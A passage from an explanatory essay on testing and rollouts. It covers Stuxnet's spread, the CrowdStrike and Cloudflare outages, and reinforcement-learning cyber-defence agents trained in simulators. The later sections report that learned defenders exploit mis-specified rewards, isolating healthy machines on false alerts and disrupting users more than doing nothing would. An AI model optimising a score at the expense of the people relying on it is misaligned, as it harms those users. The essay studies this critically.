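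Part of the officials' story could still be true. The engineer's computer might have picked up the worm from a USB stick or another Windows computer and carried it out of Natanz. One partner might also have added a feature that the other considered a mistake, which would fit the complaint about an Israeli modification. The code cannot confirm this or rule it out, because it shows what the worm could do but not how far its makers expected it to spread. They could have added the new methods deliberately and still been surprised by 100,000 infections.

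Whether a better test would have helped depends on why the worm spread so far. If the programmers had left out a check, a trial on a few ordinary computers, with one laptop moved to another network halfway through, might have exposed the fault. If they wanted the worm to spread and accepted the consequences, a test would only have confirmed that it worked. If they underestimated its reach, they would not have learned this from a small test network, because the reach depended on where contractors travelled and how other companies had connected their offices.

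### Fidelity for one component

The infections outside Iran seem to have done no physical damage. Siemens, which made the controllers, said the worm had not harmed its customers. Broad and colleagues report that it did not slow networks down either, so it avoided the overload that the Morris worm had caused. When Langner's company ran it on a rack of Siemens controllers, the payload activated only if it detected a particular configuration, which seemed to exist only in a centrifuge plant.

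This good record is some evidence of careful preparation, but weaker evidence than 100,000 infected computers might suggest. The payload could misfire only where a computer programmed suitable controllers, and most of the infected machines were probably ordinary office computers. The reports also describe tests on equipment that matched the target, but it is unknown whether the makers tried the worm on controllers that did not match. The worm may therefore have left other equipment alone more because of its design than because of the rehearsal.

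Stuxnet's spreading code needed a different test environment from its payload. A replica cascade may be accurate enough to test a payload that changes rotor speeds, but it doesn't include the outside companies the worm could spread through, such as a cement works that shares a contractor with Natanz. In Sanger's account, the worm invaded computers during the American tests, so the spreading code got some testing. Those tests could show that the worm was able to get into a computer, but little about where it would go next. The April 2010 version caused far fewer of the traced infections than the March version, though the two were almost identical. Symantec suggested that the March version might have started in a department with looser security, but the difference could also come from the small share of samples recovered.

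Stuxnet was probably discovered because it spread. Someone submitted the oldest version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but nobody recognised it for years. VirusBlokAda found the aggressive version within a year of its first known infection. That version still contained the disabled code for the valve attack, so analysts could study both payloads. The makers had programmed the worm to erase itself on 24 June 2012, but according to Langner they had no way to remove the payload from controllers already infected.

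## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, could test its software on ordinary Windows computers, whereas Stuxnet's makers had needed rare centrifuges. CrowdStrike had plenty of Windows computers and tested the software on them for months. Its customers then ran the same software without trouble for several more months. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent them a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million of their computers.

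### A security program in the kernel

CrowdStrike sells endpoint protection, security software that detects and blocks hostile activity on individual computers. The software, called the Falcon sensor, monitors events such as a program starting or a file changing. It compares each event with patterns CrowdStrike's analysts have written, and reports or blocks any activity that matches.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the computer's memory and hardware. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons why security companies prefer the kernel. Software there can monitor activity across the whole system and start before any malicious program does. It can also be faster at jobs such as inspecting heavy network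 traffic, and it is harder for an attacker with administrator rights to switch off. In an article on Channel Dive, Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, points out that a kernel program can also stop a new process before it does anything, whereas a user-mode program is notified of the process only afterwards.

The disadvantage is that Windows cannot contain a failure in the kernel. When an application fails, Windows closes it and leaves everything else running, but it halts the entire machine if kernel software reads memory that it should not.

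CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. It put new versions of the program through automated and manual tests, then released them to its own staff, then to customers who had volunteered to get them early, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent new attack patterns, which it calls Rapid Response Content, from its servers in small data files, and customers on older versions of the program still received the newest patterns. A program called the Content Validator checked each file before release, but CrowdStrike did not send the files to an early group of customers first.

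CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) correctly stresses that these files are configuration data and contain no code. However, the data determines what the code in the kernel does, so a bad file can crash a machine just as a bad program can. The faster route also bypassed Microsoft's certification programme, which requires extensive tests of every new sensor version. CrowdStrike ran those tests with the pattern files that existed at the time, and customers later ran the certified sensor with files written after certification.

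### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, the channels that programs on a Windows computer use to exchange data. The feature used a template with numbered fields, and an analyst filled in a pattern for each field. Whenever a program created a pipe, the sensor gathered facts about the event and compared them with the patterns.

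CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that gathered the facts supplied only 20 values. The company's build tools didn't compare the two numbers.

The mistake did no harm for almost five months because the 21st and last field always held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, so the sensor did not have to read the value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, and the staff who prepared the pattern file for them by hand had put a wildcard in that field throughout. On 5 March the company ran a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads. The test used patterns that match any value, which is a sensible way to make the sensor work as hard as possible but again left the last field unread. CrowdStrike released its first real set of patterns for the template that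 day and three more in April. All four sets had a wildcard in the last field and worked.

On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The Content Validator checked them against the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and found nothing wrong. The check relied on this description of the sensor and never ran the sensor, so it could not detect an error in the description.

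On each customer's machine, the sensor held a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each value. To find the 21st value, it read the memory just past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read, and treated the number there as another address. The code checked for an empty address before using it, but the leftover number was not empty. The crash reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft published show different leftover numbers, and neither pointed to valid memory. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from such an address.

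### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. A machine that received it crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the kind of activity the template covered. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute over 78 minutes, though the rate was probably higher at the start, when the file reached machines that were already online. CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, so the affected machines included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services.

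CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected the machines that had not yet received it. The others had a copy on disk, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many of them crashed again at every restart or stopped in recovery mode, where CrowdStrike could not send them a corrected file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that somebody had to apply the workaround to each computer by hand, unless an organisation's administrators could automate it. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

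### Why repeating the tests could not have found the fault

The July update crashed about 8.5 million machines. If each of the four earlier sets of patterns had run cleanly on that many machines, there would have been 34 million clean runs before the update, and the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 11 million.

The calculation is wrong because it counts machines instead of updates. All 8.5 million machines received the same patterns, so each update was a single trial repeated on every machine, and there had been only four updates. The rule of three is too rough for so small a number, but the exact formula behind it gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Four successful updates are therefore compatible with a process in which half of all updates fail.

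Even that figure assumes that the four updates were a fair sample of later ones, which they were not, because none had a specific pattern in the 21st and last field. A wildcard in that field could not cause a crash, so CrowdStrike could have run its 12 test cases a million times, or on a million different computers, without one. A specific pattern there would almost certainly have caused a crash, probably on the first run.

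The fault could appear on a single Windows computer with the sensor installed, so a more realistic test network would not have helped either. The Morris worm and Stuxnet, by contrast, spread through networks that their makers could not reproduce. The Stack criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how updates behaved on actual machines.

CrowdStrike has since added automated tests that put a specific pattern in every field of every template. These tests would have caught the fault of 19 July, but they might miss one that appears only when two particular fields both hold specific patterns. Each of the 21 fields can hold either a wildcard or a specific pattern, which gives 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million, without counting differences between the patterns themselves. CrowdStrike doesn't need to test them all, because it knows which combination it is about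 to send and can load that exact file on a few real machines first. The company now tests every new set of patterns before release.

Some of the other repairs needed no test runs. CrowdStrike's build tools now compare the number of fields in a template with the number of values the code supplies, a check the company wrote on the day of the outage. The company also changed the sensor to check the length of the list of values before reading from it, so a file that refers to a 21st value in a list of 20 no longer crashes the machine.

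### A first group of 85,000

A staged rollout might have limited the damage even if every test had missed the fault. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and then stopped, about 85,000 would have gone down and the other 8.4 million would have kept running. For a fault this severe, the first group could have been much smaller. When nearly every machine crashes, 100 machines reveal the fault as well as 85,000 do, though a large group is useful for finding rare faults. An administrator can repair 100 machines by hand in a day or two.

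Stopping a faulty update in time depends on a health signal, a measurement of whether the machines in the first group still work. A crashed computer cannot report that it has crashed, so the developer has to watch for machines that stop reporting. But machines also stop reporting when their owners switch them off. CrowdStrike says that the number of Windows sensors online typically varies by about 1% from one week to the next. If it had judged the update by that total, it could have lost all 85,000 machines in the first group and seen nothing unusual. The loss would be obvious only in a comparison between the first group and similar machines that had not yet received the file.

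Comparison matters even more for faults that affect few machines. Suppose that one computer in 1,000 crashes on a normal day for unrelated reasons. A group of 85,000 then has about 85 crashes a day, and that number can easily vary by nine in either direction by chance. An update that crashes one machine in 10,000 adds eight or nine more. The developer could not distinguish this increase from normal variation, although the same fault would cause about 850 crashes across 8.5 million machines.

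The wait between groups also has to be long enough for a fault to appear and for someone to act on it. The July fault appeared quickly because Windows creates named pipes in normal use. A fault triggered only by a restart might take days to appear, and one in a program that runs at the end of the month might take weeks.

Reaction time also matters in a staged rollout, and is easier to forget. If a rollout reached 1%, 10%, 50% and finally 100% of machines at 25-minute intervals, the last group would receive the file after 75 minutes. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the actual update, with customers around the world reporting crashes. If it had reacted no faster to crashes in the first group, it would have sent the file to everyone before it stopped. A rollout with short waits therefore needs a program that halts it when the health signal worsens, without waiting for anyone to find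 the cause.

Finally, the machines in the first group need a way to recover from a bad update. Most applications can download a corrected version, but a computer that doesn't start cannot download anything in the usual way. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes quick machine recovery, a feature that lets Microsoft send repairs to a computer stuck in the small recovery system that Windows starts when normal startup fails. Microsoft turned it on by default for home editions of Windows 11, but organisations like those hit in July 2024, which use professional and enterprise editions, have this protection only if their administrators enabled it beforehand.

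Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* suggests that customers update their less valuable machines first, which limits the harm from a bad update. But if those machines are office laptops and the more valuable ones are database servers, a fault that affects only servers may not appear until the later groups are updated. The July fault did not depend on the type of machine, so almost any choice of first machines would have exposed it.

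### The cost of waiting

Security companies had a reason to send patterns to everyone at once, because attackers change their methods and a pattern that recognises a new attack is most useful before the attack has spread. If the last group receives it a day late, those customers go a day without protection against an attack their supplier already knows how to detect. That delay may let somebody break into their computers, which is more serious than the inconvenience of waiting for an ordinary feature.

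Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much protection it costs and how much damage it prevents. Let D be the expected loss from attacks for each hour that customers wait, T the extra hours, p the chance that an update has a serious fault which staging would catch, and L the loss if that update reaches everyone. Staging is then worthwhile when

D × T < p × L.

If L is $5 billion and only one update in 10,000 has such a fault, the right side of the inequality is $500,000. Staging would be worthwhile unless the delay was likely to cost customers more than that in successful attacks. Nobody has published a value of p for CrowdStrike, and a smaller value would weaken the case for staging in proportion. One rule for all updates is a poor choice because D can be enormous for an update that stops an attack already spreading between companies, and nearly zero for one that adds a pattern that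 might be useful one day.

The update of 19 July seems to have been one of the less urgent kind. CrowdStrike released it to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and described it as part of its regular operations. A delay of several hours would probably have done its customers very little harm.

Microsoft, which also makes endpoint protection, reduces the risk of frequent updates in another way. It updates the kernel part of its product monthly, after weeks of testing and a gradual release that starts with its own employees. It sends out new threat information as often as several times a day, but only to components in user mode, where an error should not crash Windows. It also releases these updates gradually, starting with its own machines and early-access customers, but faster.

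### New rules for security vendors

CrowdStrike made similar changes soon after the outage. It now sends new patterns to a small trial group first and then to successively larger groups, collecting data from each before moving on. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the patterns. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* lists the new release process as complete, but most public information about it comes from the company, which has not published waiting times or group sizes.

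Security companies integrate their products with Windows through the Microsoft Virus Initiative. Version 3.0 of the programme requires members to release updates gradually, in successive groups and with monitoring, and to test how they would respond to an incident. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft's David Weston said that companies that did not meet the requirements could not be partners and would lose access to the systems partners use. CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it met all the new standards.

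Microsoft also began building a way for security products to run outside the kernel, in user mode, and planned to give some partners a private preview in July 2025. If the faulty code had run in user mode, it would probably have crashed the sensor but left Windows running. The computers would have lost some protection, a serious failure for a security product, but hospitals could have kept using them, and CrowdStrike could have sent a fix over the network.

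Progress has been slow. Channel Dive describes the project as still in its early stages and possibly years from completion, with about a dozen of the programme's roughly 100 members working closely on it. The obstacle is that products leaving the kernel lose the advantages that drew security companies there. A user-mode product detects events more slowly, and malware running with the same privileges can try to shut it down. Tony Anscombe of ESET, one of the companies involved, expects some products to keep parts in the kernel and move others out. Weston told CRN that safe deployment was the most important measure whether a product ran in user mode or in the kernel. This seems right, because moving to user mode changes what a bad update can break but doesn't stop the update from reaching everyone.

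The outage also led to lawsuits. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights, sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 and claimed losses of about $500 million. It argued that a test on even one computer would have revealed the fault. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta's claim of gross negligence to proceed. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports Delta's argument that a test would have revealed the fault, but a court would still have to decide whether skipping such a test was grossly negligent or an ordinary mistake.

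### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Sixteen months after the CrowdStrike outage, Cloudflare also sent a faulty security file to all its machines at once. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program, known as a bot. The model depends on a file listing the features of a request it should consider. Cloudflare (2025) explained that it rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to the entire network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

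On 18 November, Cloudflare's engineers were changing access permissions on the database that produced the file. The query that built the list did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it also returned a second set of entries for the same features, which added duplicates to the file. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, and its software reserved memory for at most 200. The new file had more than 200, although Cloudflare elsewhere says it only doubled in size. When the software that handles web traffic read the file, it hit the limit and failed, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The failures began shortly before 11:30 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

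The engineers were making the database change gradually, machine by machine. This made failures less frequent at first, but each one still affected the whole network, because the file produced by any one database machine went everywhere. If 10% of the database machines had the new permissions, and each rebuild used a database machine chosen at random, roughly one file in ten would be faulty and would disrupt the network for five minutes.

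Cloudflare's network failed, recovered when the next file happened to be good, and then failed again, which made the cause harder to find. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the company's staff suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, went down at the same time by coincidence. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, but the team did not stop producing new files until 14:24.

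Some customers' traffic passed through an older version of Cloudflare's software, which showed no error pages but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites set to block likely bots therefore turned real people away. A health signal that counted only error pages would not have detected this failure.

Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and withdrew it automatically if something went wrong. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, acknowledged that the company had never applied this process to configuration changes, which could reach 90% of its servers within seconds. By then Cloudflare had suffered a second outage. On 5 December it rushed out a configuration change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and the change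 caused about 28% of the applications behind its network to fail for about 25 minutes. Unlike CrowdStrike's update, this change was urgent. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

In May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and withdraws them automatically if measurements worsen. It covers most internal changes, including files like the one that failed in November. If Cloudflare's software receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the last good one. If it has no good file, the bot service lets traffic through without its usual check, which would keep websites online but could let bots in until somebody repaired the file.

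In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems had kept staff from reaching tools they needed for repairs, so the company also built backup ways to log in to 18 important services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 employees on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare says that if the November change happened again, the new system would stop it before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic.

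## Defence agents trained in simulated networks

The engineers at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare wrote the rules their security software followed, so they could read those rules afterwards and find the fault. A defence agent trained by reinforcement learning develops its own rules by trial and error, and these are much harder to read. Nyberg and colleagues tested such agents on a Swedish cyber range and tried to train a decision tree (a readable series of yes-or-no questions) to imitate one, but the tree did not fully represent what the agent had learned. Developers therefore rely on tests to find out what an agent will do.

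The main attraction of these agents is speed. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) argue that intruders can go from their first foothold to stealing data within minutes, faster than human analysts can respond. But an agent that acts within seconds can also disconnect a hospital ward or a payroll office before anyone checks whether the alarm is real.

### How a defence agent learns

At each step of training, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. The observation is usually a short list of facts about each machine, such as whether a detector has raised an alert. The agent can wait, and it may also be able to isolate a machine from the rest of the network, restore it to a clean state, or set up a decoy, a fake machine or service meant to attract intruders. The attacker, the users and the machines are all part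 of the environment, which the agent can influence but not control.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Nyberg and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps later counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Each step on their range lasted 30 seconds, so 100 steps took 50 minutes. With five-second steps, the same discount would apply after about eight minutes, and damage an hour away would count for much less, so the developer has to choose γ and the step length together.

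An untrained agent acts more or less at random and needs many episodes, or complete attempts, to improve. Du and Kiekintveld trained theirs on eight copies of an emulated network for three days. Each episode had 100 steps and took about eight minutes, so the eight copies could complete at most about 4,300 episodes, or 430,000 steps. That is less than a quarter of the two million steps the Swedish agents took in a simulator.

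### A perfect score with the office cut off

Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained without simulated users may learn to defend a network well while seriously disrupting its normal traffic.

Suppose a simulator contains 100 office computers, an attacker and no users. At every step the agent loses 2 points for each compromised computer, but it loses nothing for isolating a computer. If q is the probability that a computer with an alert is compromised, isolating it saves an average of 2q points a step. The best policy is therefore to isolate every computer with an alert, even if q is one in a thousand. The policy also looks precise in the simulator, because without users nearly every alert comes from the attacker.

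On a live network, people mistype passwords and run unusual programs, and some of this sets off alerts. If each computer has a 1% chance of a false alert in any 30-second step, its chance of having none in two hours (240 steps) is 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 9%. The agent would therefore cut off about 91 of the 100 computers in two hours, even with no attack.

The developer could deduct c points from the agent's score at each step for each isolated computer. Isolating a computer would then raise the expected score only if 2q were greater than c, where q is the probability that the computer is compromised. With a penalty of 1 point, the computer would have to be more likely compromised than not. But the agent also learns from the simulator how far to trust an alert. If the simulator never produces false alerts, the agent learns that q is close to 1 and goes on isolating everything. Training therefore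 needs both a realistic penalty for disruption and realistic false alerts.

### The first training environments

*CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021) described an early attempt to measure how well trained agents transfer to more realistic networks. CybORG was a training environment from researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It defined each action both as a change to the data in a simulator and as a command on an emulated network in Amazon's cloud, so the same agent could train in one and run in the other.

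The agents in this first test were attackers that had to take full control of a Windows server on a network of three machines. In the simulator, every training run produced an agent that could do so within ten actions. The researchers then ran 21 trained agents ten times each on the emulated network, and 139 of the 210 runs (66%) succeeded.

Almost half of the agents behind this average succeeded every time, and four never did. One agent failed because it did not use a command needed to route its attack around the firewall. It had probably learned to rely on a feature of the simulator's observations that the emulated network did not reproduce. Du and Kiekintveld reasonably cite the 66% as evidence that policies transfer poorly from simulators, but it is only indirect evidence about defenders.

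CybORG became the basis of the CAGE challenges, international competitions for defence agents. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a CybORG network that represents a manufacturing plant, where the defender's main task is to protect the server that keeps the plant running. It also states that combining simulation with emulation ensures a minimal gap, which the 2021 test does not support. In that test, running the agents on an emulated network revealed the gap, but somebody still had to correct the simulator.

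Later environments addressed some of CybORG's limits. NASimEmu (2023), which trains attackers, matches each simulated action to a module of Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computers, and varies the size and shape of the network. Cyberwheel, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lets researchers describe new networks in separate files and includes an emulator. But according to *The MAL Simulator*, a defender in Cyberwheel can only add and remove decoys, so it never faces decisions that can harm a live network, such as whether to disconnect a payroll server.

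*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) trained defenders in a simulator built on the same modelling language as the later Swedish work. It predicted that the defenders would perform differently on real alerts, and left measuring the difference to future work.

### Learned defenders compared with doing nothing

Nyberg and colleagues made such a measurement in 2026 on the 37-machine range described earlier. They compared four automated defenders. One did nothing. A second followed a fixed rule and acted against every alert it could. The third and fourth had trained in the simulator, but only the fourth had trained with errors in its alerts. In its training, each type of attack step had a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed one. Five people with experience of reading security logs did the same job through a dashboard and a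 simple web form.

Every defender lost points for both attacks and disruption. In each 30-second step, it lost 7 points for each office computer the attacker controlled, 5 for each one the defender had switched off and 2.5 for each one the defender had isolated. The defenders had no command to bring a machine back into service, so isolating a healthy office computer at the start of a two-hour trial lost the defender 2.5 × 240 = 600 points.

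Lore, the automated attacker, used two strategies. In the direct attack it ignored machines off the fastest path to the payroll server, and in the wide attack it chose targets more randomly. The table gives the average total penalty per trial, so lower is better.

| Defender | Direct attack, no users | Direct attack, users | Wide attack, no users | Wide attack, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
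| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned without alert errors | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned with alert errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | not tested | 2,956 | not tested | 2,875 |

Against the direct attack, doing nothing worked better than any automated defence. The fixed rule and the agent trained without alert errors were worse than doing nothing in all four conditions. Only the agent trained with alert errors defended the network more efficiently than the fixed rule overall. The other learned agent did worse than the fixed rule every time, although Nyberg and colleagues conclude that learned agents were more efficient overall.

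The main reason was false alerts. When simulated users were present during the direct attack, the disruption caused by the better learned agent's defence rose from 1,541 points to 4,157. The damage from the attack stayed at about 1,660, so the extra disruption gave almost no extra protection. The other learned agent's defence caused 11,770 points of disruption in the same condition, as much as switching off ten office computers for the whole two hours.

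The people suffered slightly more damage from the direct attack than the better of the learned agents, but spent only 815 points on defence. Against the wide attack, they cut the total cost by about 74% compared with doing nothing. Only two people faced that attack, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result shows that a defender with the same two commands could do far better than the agents.

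The better learned agent's advantage against the wide attack is less certain than it appears in the table. With users present, its penalty was about 2,300 points (21%) smaller than the penalty for doing nothing. But its results varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 4,745 points. Each agent had about 30 trials spread evenly over four conditions, or seven or eight in each. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 1,700 points, and a reduction only 1.3 times that size could be due to chance. The reduction without users was larger, which makes chance a less likely explanation for both results together but does not rule it out.

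All these comparisons depend on how many points are assigned to the damage from an attack. In the direct attack with users, the better learned agent prevented about 1,230 points of damage, but its defensive actions counted for 4,157 points against it. Damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the agent was worth running. Without users, it would have to count 1.25 times as much, close to the 30% increase that Nyberg and colleagues estimate. An organisation that fears data theft much more than a few hours of disruption could reasonably choose such weights.

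The length of the trial also favours doing nothing. Nyberg and colleagues chose two hours because Lore needed about that long to reach its goals, and the score excludes anything that happens later. On a live network, an intruder can stay for months if nobody stops it.

### Varying the training conditions

Training with alert errors, a form of domain randomisation, helped. With users present, the agent trained this way incurred 56% less cost than the other learned agent in the direct attack and 40% less in the wide one. It also learned to wait more often, in 94% of its decisions compared with 85% for the other agent.

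But the training covered too narrow a span of false-alert rates. A rate of 1% means about two false alerts for each type of attack step in 240 steps, while the cyber range produced about four without users and eight with them. Raising the simulator's rate to 3.3% would be an easy improvement, but its random errors would still fall evenly on all machines, whereas people cause alerts in patterns. In Du and Kiekintveld's test network, an administrator's routine health check produced a scan that looked exactly like an intruder's. An agent trained on scattered errors has not been trained on innocent sequences of alerts that resemble an attack.

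Changes to the network itself caused less trouble. Earlier learned defenders usually took a fixed-length list as input, so developers had to retrain them whenever somebody added a machine. The Swedish agents took a database of machines and their connections, which could grow or shrink. When Nyberg and colleagues removed machines at random from a set of three, no agent's results changed significantly. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because none of the three machines was on the attacker's direct route.

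A change of attacker can be much harder to handle. *The MAL Simulator* also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and found that the defenders did significantly worse against it than against scripted attackers. The later trials on the range used only Lore, so they don't show how the agents would cope with an opponent that had learned to beat them. The group also did not analyse in depth how well its simulator predicted events on the emulated network. With unreliable alerts, a learned agent beat the fixed rule both in the simulator and on the emulated network, but nobody has established whether the simulator's numerical scores were also accurate.

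Moving an agent into a simulator that somebody else designed is a tougher test of how it handles variation. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* did this with attack agents trained in Cyberwheel. It translated each simulator's observations and actions into common stages of an attack, such as finding a service or exploiting it. With this translation alone, an agent that won 99.1% of its episodes in Cyberwheel won only 47.4% in a second simulator, NetSecGame. A second agent, which also used a neural network trained to make observations from the two simulators look alike, won 60.5% in Cyberwheel and 45.2% in NetSecGame. The first agent led by 38.6 percentage points in Cyberwheel but by only 2.2 in NetSecGame, so a developer who compared the two only in Cyberwheel would have greatly overestimated the first agent's advantage.

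In a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, translation alone never won, while translation with the added network won all 20 episodes. If the episodes were independent, 20 wins out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The added network also needs sample observations from the target. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a live network somebody would have to gather them without doing harm.

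The experiment provides much weaker evidence about emulated networks. It compared how often transferred agents used each type of action with how often an agent on the emulated network did. The difference was small, 0.085 on a scale where 0 means identical proportions, compared with 0.111 for an agent that had not been transferred. But this measure ignores the order of actions, so it cannot distinguish an agent that scans a machine before attacking it from one that attacks first. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* leaves full results on the emulated network to future work, so it has not yet shown that the transferred agents succeed there.

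### Generated simulators and direct training

Another remedy is to generate the simulator from a network instead of writing it by hand. CyGIL, a training environment that Li, Fayad and Taylor introduced in 2021, originally ran on an emulated network. Its developers later generated a simulator from that network and reported that agents trained in the simulator transferred fully to the emulated network.

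This result shows that an automatic method can preserve what an agent needs to know about a particular network. It could avoid errors like the one in CybORG, where the simulator's observations included information that the emulated network did not provide. But the agents were tested only on the network used to generate their simulator, so the result does not show how they would perform on others. If the emulated network has no users, the generated simulator will have none either, and an agent that isolates every suspicious machine may transfer perfectly between them. A developer could generate a simulator from a live network, but would first need recordings of attacks on it and of what happened when someone isolated its machines.

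Some researchers train directly on an emulated network. According to Nyberg and colleagues, Iturbe and colleagues did this on four machines, with no users apart from the attacker. Du and Kiekintveld used eight machines and added scripted users who browsed websites, queried databases and transferred files. Isolating a machine interrupted these users, and the agent lost points for it.

Three days was not long enough to train a conventional agent well, so the FOE-Dreamer system also learns a world model, a program that predicts what the network will do next. It runs a batch of episodes on the emulated network, uses the recordings to improve the world model, and then practises against the model's predictions. It then takes the improved policy back to the emulated network and repeats the cycle. Most of the practice therefore still takes place in a simulation, but the system learns that simulation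 from real software and keeps updating it.

On that network, FOE-Dreamer lost an average of 48 points an episode against a cautious attacker that withdrew when it suspected a decoy, compared with 102 for the better of two conventional learning methods, 138 for a fixed rule and 178 for doing nothing. Against a bolder attacker it lost 38 points, compared with 76, 88 and 285 respectively. Direct training exposed the agent to delays that a simple simulator might omit. Isolating a machine took less than a second and rebooting it took two to six seconds, and the agent learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good.

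Du and Kiekintveld expected training on the network itself to remove the gap between simulator and network, but they did not compare FOE-Dreamer with an agent trained in a good simulator and then transferred. Their experiment shows that FOE-Dreamer learns faster than two other methods on the same network. They tested it against the two scripted attackers it had trained on, so its performance against a new attacker is unknown.

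During training, the test network also gave FOE-Dreamer a record of the attacker's actual actions and targets, which the system used to learn to predict the attacker's next move. The conventional methods it beat did not have this record. The finished agent doesn't need it, but training the same way on a live network would require already knowing what the intruders there were doing.

The system's treatment of users is also only partly realistic. Its world model separates the effects of the defender's actions from users' background activity, and assumes that users behave the same whatever the defender does. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that isolating or rebooting a machine breaks this assumption because it ends users' sessions. When users suddenly became busier, the model briefly failed to separate their activity from the effects of the defender's actions. Before the agent had identified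 which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine, which disrupted users for no benefit.

### Security products that make their own decisions

Most of these experiments assume that a defence does what the agent tells it to. Many companies already run endpoint protection that acts by itself, so an agent on their networks would share control with it. Prinos and Brush (2026) tested this arrangement in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, using Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial security product, on eight machines in Microsoft's cloud. Their agents were language models, not products of reinforcement learning. The agents chose which protective rules to switch on, and NodeZero, a commercial program, then attacked the network. The researchers ran 20 such attacks.

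The rules that the agents chose accounted for only 1.8% of the recorded blocks in tests with one language model and 0.7% with the other. Nearly all the rest came from Defender's own automatic response. In one comparison, scoring the agents by total blocks would have favoured the agent that switched on no protections. The automatic response blocked 926 actions in a single attack with that agent, compared with 36 over two attacks with its rival, which had switched on three protections.

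Defender also behaved differently from day to day. On 18 May, before any agent had changed the settings, its automatic response blocked 111 actions during an attack. Two days later, with the same settings, it blocked 991. This was probably due partly to old alerts, because Defender treated machines with many unresolved alerts as high-risk and intervened more readily. Prinos and Brush later cleared the alerts between tests. But new types of block also appeared during the same period, so Microsoft may have changed the product as well.

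A simple simulator might give each protective rule a fixed chance of stopping each kind of attack. Such a simulator could not represent a product whose response depends on last week's alerts, or one that its manufacturer changes during the experiment. More training episodes would only teach the agent more about the fixed chances. Even a good emulated network can go out of date if it contains such a product.

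Defender's records were also hard to interpret. A rule meant to stop the theft of passwords from memory fired 55 times, mostly in response to ordinary Windows processes and never within a minute of a matching attack. The rule may have been stopping the wrong programs, or it may have stopped some attacks without leaving a separate entry, because Defender records such events at most once an hour for each process. An agent trained on these records could easily learn to treat a useful rule as useless. No one was working at the laboratory's computers, so the tests also could not measure how much a badly chosen rule would have interrupted users.

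### The remaining step to a live network

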